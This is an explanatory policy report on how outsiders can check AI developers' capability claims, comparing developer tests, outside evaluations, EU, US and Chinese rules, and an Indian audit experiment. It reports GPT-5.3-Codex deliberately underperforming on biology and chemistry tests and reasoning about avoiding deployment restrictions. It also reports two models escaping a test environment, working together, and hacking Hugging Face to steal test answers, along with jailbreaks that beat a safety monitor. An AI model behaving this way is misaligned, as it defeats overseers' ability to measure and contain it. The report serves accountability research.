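Poorly chosen tests can also overstate danger. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated computer networks are easier to attack than a well-protected target because they lack the same defences and monitoring. Its hacking puzzles understate danger because they follow scripted routes and don't test skills such as planning a long campaign.

Developers can also underestimate a model's abilities by putting too little effort into running a good test. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge. The model sometimes stopped early, often because it had given up or asked for a hint despite instructions not to. Irregular told it to continue in these cases, where a less persistent tester would have recorded a failure.

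Refusals have a similar effect. On one biology test, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which lowered its published score. To account for this, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The same cautious rule would raise Larkbook's invented hacking score from 12% to 42%.

Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on biology and chemistry questions, even without an explicit goal that encouraged it. In some cases the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Such evidence is unusual for a commercial model.

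The version that testers examine may differ from the one released. Irregular and Apollo both tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI describes as representative. OpenAI also had experts attack the safety monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers, but they used GPT-5.2 models. OpenAI thinks using the new model would probably not have changed the results much. That is plausible for a monitor, but a model's abilities can change a great deal between versions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The early one was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was much better.

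Developers also set the thresholds, and a small difference in score can matter. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its hacking was not consistent enough. On OpenAI's consistency benchmark, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 87% of attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 90%, a gap of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each). OpenAI had stronger evidence from its simulated networks, where the number of completed scenarios rose from eight to 12 out of 15. It called GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and wrote that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of release.

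The definition of Critical caused a more serious disagreement. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify as Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models appeared to have done this. One of them, Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the definition also mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether these qualified.

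OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical, but replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and it paused some internal work until it had better security. This shows that OpenAI was willing to apply its highest threshold to a model, but not whether it should have done so in July.

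Finally, developers choose what to publish and when. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. In early August, its staff revealed more at a security conference, including that the models had worked together through message boards. The company and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). For about five weeks, outsiders had to judge the incident from a partial account. OpenAI had promised to publish once its review was complete, and a thorough investigation takes time.

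Developers sometimes leave information out deliberately. The GPT-5.3-Codex card summarizes an internal report on safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI withheld details that could help attackers. Keeping those details from attackers is a good reason to omit them, but readers can't check whether it applies to everything missing from the summary.

### What most agent developers disclose

OpenAI publishes far more than most companies that sell agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025.

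The selection began with 95 candidate agents found by AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, act on other systems and handle varied tasks. It also had to be important in at least one way, such as attracting 10,000 internet searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. The 30 that passed were 12 chat assistants, five agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 platforms for automating office work.

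The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents and gave the companies four weeks to correct them. Only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

| What the researchers found | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
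| Published scores on ability benchmarks | 9 |

Developers had published ability scores for nine agents but results from internal safety tests for only five. This fits their incentives, since ability scores attract customers. Of the 240 safety entries across all agents, 135 (56%) were blank. Office platforms had the highest share of blanks, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had information in all eight safety categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in only one.

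A blank means that the researchers found no public information. They used a different label when they could confirm that something did not exist. Developers can test their agents without publishing the details. The software company HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm test its agents for security weaknesses, but published neither the methods nor the results. Other developers may have run tests without mentioning them. The researchers looked for tests of the agent, not its underlying model, so an agent built on a well-tested model could still have blank entries.

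The index therefore measures disclosure. It can't show how many developers skipped safety tests, how many hid bad results, or whether agents with complete entries are safer, because the researchers did not test the agents themselves. They read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed documents in other languages. Larkbook would not have qualified for the index, because it does only bookkeeping. Small firms like Fenwick may disclose more or less than the companies in the index.

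### When outsiders test the same model

Comparing a developer's results with an outsider's is a more direct check than counting disclosures. Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex allow such a comparison because Irregular also ran them on two earlier models.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
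| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI's own tests showed a clear improvement from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.3-Codex. Of the 11 simulated networks for which OpenAI reports results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten, compared with seven for GPT-5.2-thinking. In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.2-thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks.

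Irregular ran GPT-5.2-thinking with different supporting software, which may explain some of the difference. But if the older model really was as capable, OpenAI was either too cautious in rating the new one High or not cautious enough with the old one. Readers who saw only OpenAI's results would have had no reason to question the ratings.

The view of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was closer to OpenAI's. CAISI used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in real software. The model kept making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

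OpenAI's experts spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safety monitor. They found six, or one for every 229 hours of work, and OpenAI took this as evidence that getting past the monitor required a lot of effort. When the British institute AISI tested the safeguards, it developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

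These results are not directly comparable, because the experts' jailbreaks had to work on all six of OpenAI's example requests, while AISI's worked on 78% of a set of requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI also observed that its more skilled testers found jailbreaks faster. But both groups found that jailbreaks could beat the monitor, and AISI's result suggests that 229 hours is a poor estimate of the time a skilled attacker would need.

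OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that make its safeguards look weak. But it summarised each outside test in a few paragraphs of its own system card, and readers can't tell what the summaries leave out. An evaluator that publishes its own report, as AISI did for Mythos Preview, gives the public a better check.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos

Developers may also have reasons to overstate danger, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. The company also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to help organisations secure important software.

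Some people doubted that the model justified this. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at both skills.

In June, Epoch AI examined the public evidence by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to write exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. It thought earlier comparisons had not shown this because some used the weaker early version of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

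AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* supports this, reporting a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

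The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked software project, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos could find more than its predecessors with a weaker prompt, because the older models needed more detailed instructions. If so, Mythos would be a larger advance for novices than for experts who could already get good results from older models.

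Anthropic's claim about exploits is well supported, but its claim about finding flaws remains unproven. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

The review was not completely independent, because some of the scores came from developers. One was a perfect score on a benchmark that Anthropic created and ran itself. AISI's tests don't rely on developers' scores, so they are particularly valuable evidence for the claim about exploits.

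### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own Preparedness Framework, which a new California law had made binding. The framework requires special safeguards for models that reach its High level of hacking ability, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

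OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. It explained this in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

The critics had a good argument about the text. OpenAI conceded that its wording could suggest that any model with High hacking ability needed the safeguards when used inside the company. It published its narrower interpretation with the first model for which the difference mattered. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he found nothing ambiguous in the relevant documents. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

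OpenAI's interpretation still makes practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long is less able to carry out a complicated plan against its developer. The company had also been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months. But it reviewed activity only afterwards, and acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate as a formal safeguard.

The deciding question was therefore whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no reliable test for it. CAISI's observation that the model could make progress for tens of hours is some evidence against the company, although it is unclear from the card how much CAISI's experts helped the model. The Hugging Face attack in July is weaker evidence, because the models that reportedly worked on their own for days were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

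The dispute was about safeguards, so it is not evidence that OpenAI under-reported the model's hacking ability. OpenAI had rated the model High without being sure that it deserved the rating. The case does show how much outsiders can do with published documents. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's promises with its card without special access, though it would have had little to compare if OpenAI had published less.

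But it could not resolve the disagreement. Only OpenAI had the internal evidence, and California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can see evidence that outsiders can't, and they decide much of what outside evaluators learn. This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 attracted so much attention. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

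OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. The researchers gave separate accounts.

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
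- Balesni said he believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give specific reasons. It also did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information about Astra to the press, and worried that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access.

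An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company that holds dangerous information needs rules about sharing it, and may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. The researchers have a reason to present their dismissal as a matter of principle. None of the accounts suggests that OpenAI concealed a dangerous ability or interfered with METR's findings. METR published a detailed report on the attack in late August, before the dismissals.

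The case nonetheless exposes a weakness in voluntary outside evaluation. METR worked at OpenAI's invitation, and its technical contact was an OpenAI employee whom the company could dismiss. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the next employee in that role may share less with evaluators if the limits on disclosure are unclear. This fear is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether staff have become more reluctant to speak.

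Outsiders also have trouble learning who in a company is responsible for these judgements. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams had taken on some of the work, but disagreed about whether this amounted to breaking up the team. Such a change could make the assessments better or worse, and outsiders can't tell which from an organisation chart.

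An insider was essential in the Volkswagen case too, but that employee was talking to a regulator that could block sales, which METR cannot do. METR's position would be stronger if its access and right to publish did not depend on the developer's goodwill. The people running a register could encourage this by asking model makers for outside evaluators' full reports and the terms under which the evaluators worked.

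## Which laws accept a developer's own word

Unlike a register, a government can require a model maker to provide evidence and punish a false answer. The European Union, several American states and China now have rules on what AI developers must declare. Most of these rules leave the testing to the developer. The rules also rarely apply to a small firm like Fenwick, and none requires a developer to list everything its agent can do.

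### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It sorts AI systems by the purpose their "provider", usually the developer, intends for them. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, policing and lending to individuals. When it drafted the Act, the European Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

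The provider of a listed system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The provider then checks for itself that it has met these requirements and signs a declaration of conformity, much as a kettle maker does under Module A. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only listed systems that an outside body may have to check.

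The Act is more lenient than the product laws that withdraw self-declaration where no harmonised standard exists. It applies that safeguard to biometric systems but not to the other seven areas. A company selling software that ranks job applicants may therefore assess itself even if the relevant standard is unfinished. The Commission can write substitute specifications if the standards bodies refuse the work or miss their deadline, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Until there is a standard or a substitute specification, the provider decides what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

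### Opting out of the high-risk list

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system falls within a listed area. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, sets out four grounds for this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement.
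- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The system must also pose no significant risk of harm. A system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask, but nobody has to approve it.

Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, tasks such as formatting documents and transcribing interviews may qualify for the exemption, but ranking candidates or identifying risk indicators probably won't, according to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*.

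The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also limit the effect of a provider's disclaimer. If Fenwick's terms of service ruled out credit decisions but its advertising showed Larkbook assessing borrowers, the system would still count as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

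### The public database and the 2026 amendments

Providers must enter most listed systems in an EU database, including those they have judged not to be high-risk. Providers fill in the entries themselves, and the public can read most of them, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Police, migration and border systems go into a restricted section. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water supply, go into national registers.

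The database's checks resemble those of today's agent registries. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for what appears to be a trial version of the database, says that a provider must prove its identity. For each high-risk system, the provider uploads its declaration of conformity and its instructions for use. Only biometric systems need a certificate from an outside body.

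The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. They changed the dates more than the registration rules.

| | Original Act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses apply from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products apply from | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider registers a listed system that it judges not high-risk | Yes | Yes |
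| That entry names the ground for the exemption | Yes | Yes |
| That entry summarises the provider's reasons | Yes | No |
| That entry lists the countries where the system is on sale | Yes | No |
| Authorities can ask for the full reasoning | Yes | Yes |

The delay makes it unclear when registration starts. Lawmakers postponed the parts of the Act that classify systems and set out providers' duties, but the European Commission's *Article 49*, which contains the duty to register, is in a part they did not postpone. Taken literally, the Act has required registration since 2 August 2026. But a provider can't know whether it must register a system until the classification rules apply, so the sensible reading is that nobody has to register before December 2027. The drafting was hasty elsewhere too, as Article 49 still refers to the list of countries that the same amendments deleted.

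### Larkbook under the AI Act

The Commission considers agents to be AI systems like any other, not a separate legal category, so how the law treats Larkbook depends on the job Fenwick gives it.

| What Fenwick sells Larkbook to do | Status | Entry in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to payments | Not on the list | None |
| The same, with the ability to run code | Not on the list | None |
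| Also copy individuals' payment records into a form for a lender's staff | Listed if it is part of a credit assessment, but perhaps exempt | Purpose and ground for the exemption |
| Also score individuals' ability to repay a loan | High-risk | Declaration of conformity and instructions |

The second row matters most for an agent register. The Act classifies Larkbook by its purpose, so adding the ability to run code doesn't change its classification, and Fenwick doesn't have to tell anyone about it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system whose intended purpose matches no listed use cannot be high-risk under the list. The EU database will therefore be a poor guide to what agents can do, even if every entry is true.

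Fenwick's word decides the third row. Copying figures into a form looks like preparatory work, but if Larkbook also marks late payers in red, it has arguably begun to assess them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, asks when a system starts to evaluate somebody's creditworthiness. Fenwick is the first to answer that question, and the public entry will list the exemption but not why Larkbook qualifies.

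In the fourth row, Fenwick can't use the exemption, because scoring people's finances is profiling. It must meet the full requirements, but it still does its own testing of Larkbook. If Larkbook's instructions claimed 99% accuracy, that figure would become part of a legal declaration, and inspectors could ask for the test behind it.

Fenwick can also sell the scoring version without meeting the high-risk rules if it starts before 2 December 2027, but only until it makes a significant change to the design. Fenwick would be the first to judge whether a new underlying model is a significant change. This gap is much larger for agents than for lifts, because a developer may replace an agent's model several times a year.

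A high-risk label would also help Fenwick learn what its rented model can do. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its model and tools, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. Fenwick can't use the rule while Larkbook only keeps books.

### Separate rules for the models underneath

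EU law places other duties on the makers of general-purpose models, such as the one Larkbook runs on. Makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and manage the risks they could pose across society. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can help qualify it for this group, and the code of practice for these makers covers use in agents.

The model maker may therefore have to test for hacking ability, while Fenwick has no such duty. This division is reasonable because Fenwick probably couldn't do the test properly. But the model maker doesn't know which tools Fenwick has attached, so perhaps neither company has tested the combination of model and tools that clients use.

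Three American states have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless they are made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

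Under this law, a developer writes the framework that the state will hold it to. A regulator can check fairly easily whether the developer did what it promised, but will find it much harder to prove that the developer understated what its model can do, especially if the developer tested the model poorly and believed the result.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York has also opened a register, but it lists only developers, not their models or agents.

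Illinois goes further with SB 315, which starts to apply in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own framework would miss a dangerous ability that the framework didn't tell the company to look for.

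### Testing by the American government

The federal government can test models itself before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor would probably hesitate to refuse a test.

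In principle, this is the strongest check in any of these systems, because someone other than the developer can test the model before customers get it. But The Information (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough the tests are, and a registrar can't use the results because they aren't published.

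### China's standards, filings and pact

China's rules come closest to registering agents. On 26 June 2026, its market regulator published seven national standards on how agents connect to each other. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the standards aim to create a single identity system for all agents, using identity codes. They also cover how agents find each other, work together and call outside tools, according to Li (2026) in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*.

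An agent needs some description of what it does if other agents are to find it. Neither account mentions testing whether these descriptions are true, so declared abilities are apparently recorded but not checked. The reported benefits are secure connections, lower development costs and faster product launches. A national system of identity codes would still help with enforcement by making the owner of a misdescribed agent easier to trace.

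China's older filing rules do involve testing. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies whose AI services are open to the public and could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were also questioning companies' models directly. These tests checked whether the answers were politically acceptable, so a model could pass even if it was far better at hacking than its developer had declared.

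On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary pact on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including building "robust verification and trust mechanisms". The companies accept oversight by industry associations and the public, but for now the pact relies on their own promises, as the report mentions no penalties for breaking them.

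### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who declares | Against what standard | Who tests | When | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk listed systems | Provider | The Act's requirements; standards are late | Provider, or an outside body for some biometric systems | Before sale, from December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, listed systems judged not high-risk | Provider | Four grounds in the Act | Nobody, unless an authority investigates | Before sale, from December 2027 | The same, if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules |
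| California, New York and Illinois | Large model developer | Mainly its own framework | Developer; Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028 | Around release, and after incidents | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or for a first violation in New York |
| US testing before release | Developer gives access | Unpublished | Government | Up to 30 days before release | No set fine, but the government has used export controls |
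| China, filing of public AI services | Provider | Mainly rules on content | Provider and officials | Before launch | Correction orders or suspension |
| China, agent standards | Agent's owner | Formats for identity and connection | No tests of ability reported | When the agent connects to others | None reported |

None of these jurisdictions appears to require companies to register agents simply because they are agents. The EU registers some systems based on their purpose, New York registers developers, and China has a standard for identifying agents but no reported ban on selling one without an identification code. The 2026 EU amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that assessment bodies can apply to examine.

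### Why regulators accept self-assessment

According to the AI Act's preamble, lawmakers limited the role of professional certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers had little experience with AI beyond ordinary product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed uses if self-assessment works badly and enough qualified bodies exist.

Events since then partly support this caution. The European Union blamed the 2026 delay on late standards and on the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks. If every hiring or lending system had needed an outside certificate in August 2026, many honest companies would have had nobody to issue one, but late standards also weaken self-assessment.

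Critics object most strongly to the exemption, because the company that benefits from it also decides whether it applies. More than 100 civil society organisations asked lawmakers to remove it in 2023. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that exempt systems should no longer have to register. The EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that this would weaken accountability and encourage companies to claim the exemption without good reason. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement but, to cut costs, stopped requiring companies to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption.

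This compromise seems to save providers little work while removing a good deal of useful information. The provider must write the full reasoning anyway, so a summary would take perhaps an hour. Without the summary, a journalist or competitor can see that Fenwick claims to do "preparatory" work, but not its reasons for the claim. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex largely because OpenAI had published its interpretation of its own rules. Authorities can still ask any provider for its reasoning, but with the shorter entry they have less information for deciding whom to ask.

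Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly buy time. On that view, requiring outside testing would make the overregulation worse.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody can have broken them. When they do apply, the size of the fines will matter less to a small firm than the chance of an inspection. The Act caps fines for small firms at the lower of its two limits. If Fenwick's turnover were €2 million, its maximum fine would be 3% of that, or €60,000. If authorities examined one such firm in 50, the expected fine for a false classification would be at most €1,200, which is probably less than the cost of complying. The expected fine for an honest mistake is lower still, because the authority first gives the provider time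 to correct it.

Large companies will face a regulator with stronger powers. The amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The office can order a company to give access to a system, enter its premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The AI Office would normally oversee an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. A national authority would oversee Larkbook, because Fenwick rents the model it runs on.

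The three state laws do not appear to have led to any public penalty, including over the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports tougher enforcement there this year, but attributes it to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to industry-specific rules.

The clearest action against false claims of ability has come under ordinary consumer law. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, accused Workado of falsely claiming 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing. The company agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. A regulator could treat Larkbook's "99% of entries correct" the same way, without any special law on agents. Consumer law works against overclaiming because buyers have paid for an ability that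 testing can show the product lacks. There seems to be no comparable case against a company that left a dangerous ability out of its description.

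## An audit experiment in India and what it implies for checking a register

An outside auditor may have as much reason to please a developer as the developer's own staff do. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and a register could ask Fenwick for a laboratory's report on Larkbook, but neither would help much if the auditor writes what the client wants to read. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of the factories in their study, then had other people repeat the measurements.

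### Why the auditors reported false figures

Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and files the results. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

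Audit prices were so low that many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and most of the plants made textiles. Plants could shop around for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors business.

To find out what the plants emitted, the researchers paid engineering colleges to make unannounced back-checks, or repeat tests by a second party. Auditors reported that 93% of plants under the ordinary system met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but only 41% met it in the back-checks. Auditors also reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. If plants had been carefully staying just within the limit, the back-checks would have shown the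 same cluster, so the auditors had almost certainly invented many of their readings.

These auditors under-reported something harmful, so the experiment is more relevant to dangerous abilities than most of the European product tests are.

### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

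- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
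- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The parts support each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors could still profit from being lenient, even with back-checks. If the fee were below cost, an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements.

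### More truthful reports and somewhat less pollution

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

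False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The cluster of particulate readings just under the limit shrank but did not disappear, so some auditors were still making up figures.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they faced back-checks and a fixed fee, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

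About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

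The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were severe, meaning a closure notice or an order to cut off the plant's power. When a plant emitted more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of responses were severe. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and the others very little reason. Accurate tests of agents would likewise change little if a register did nothing about false entries.

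### How far the result carries over to agents

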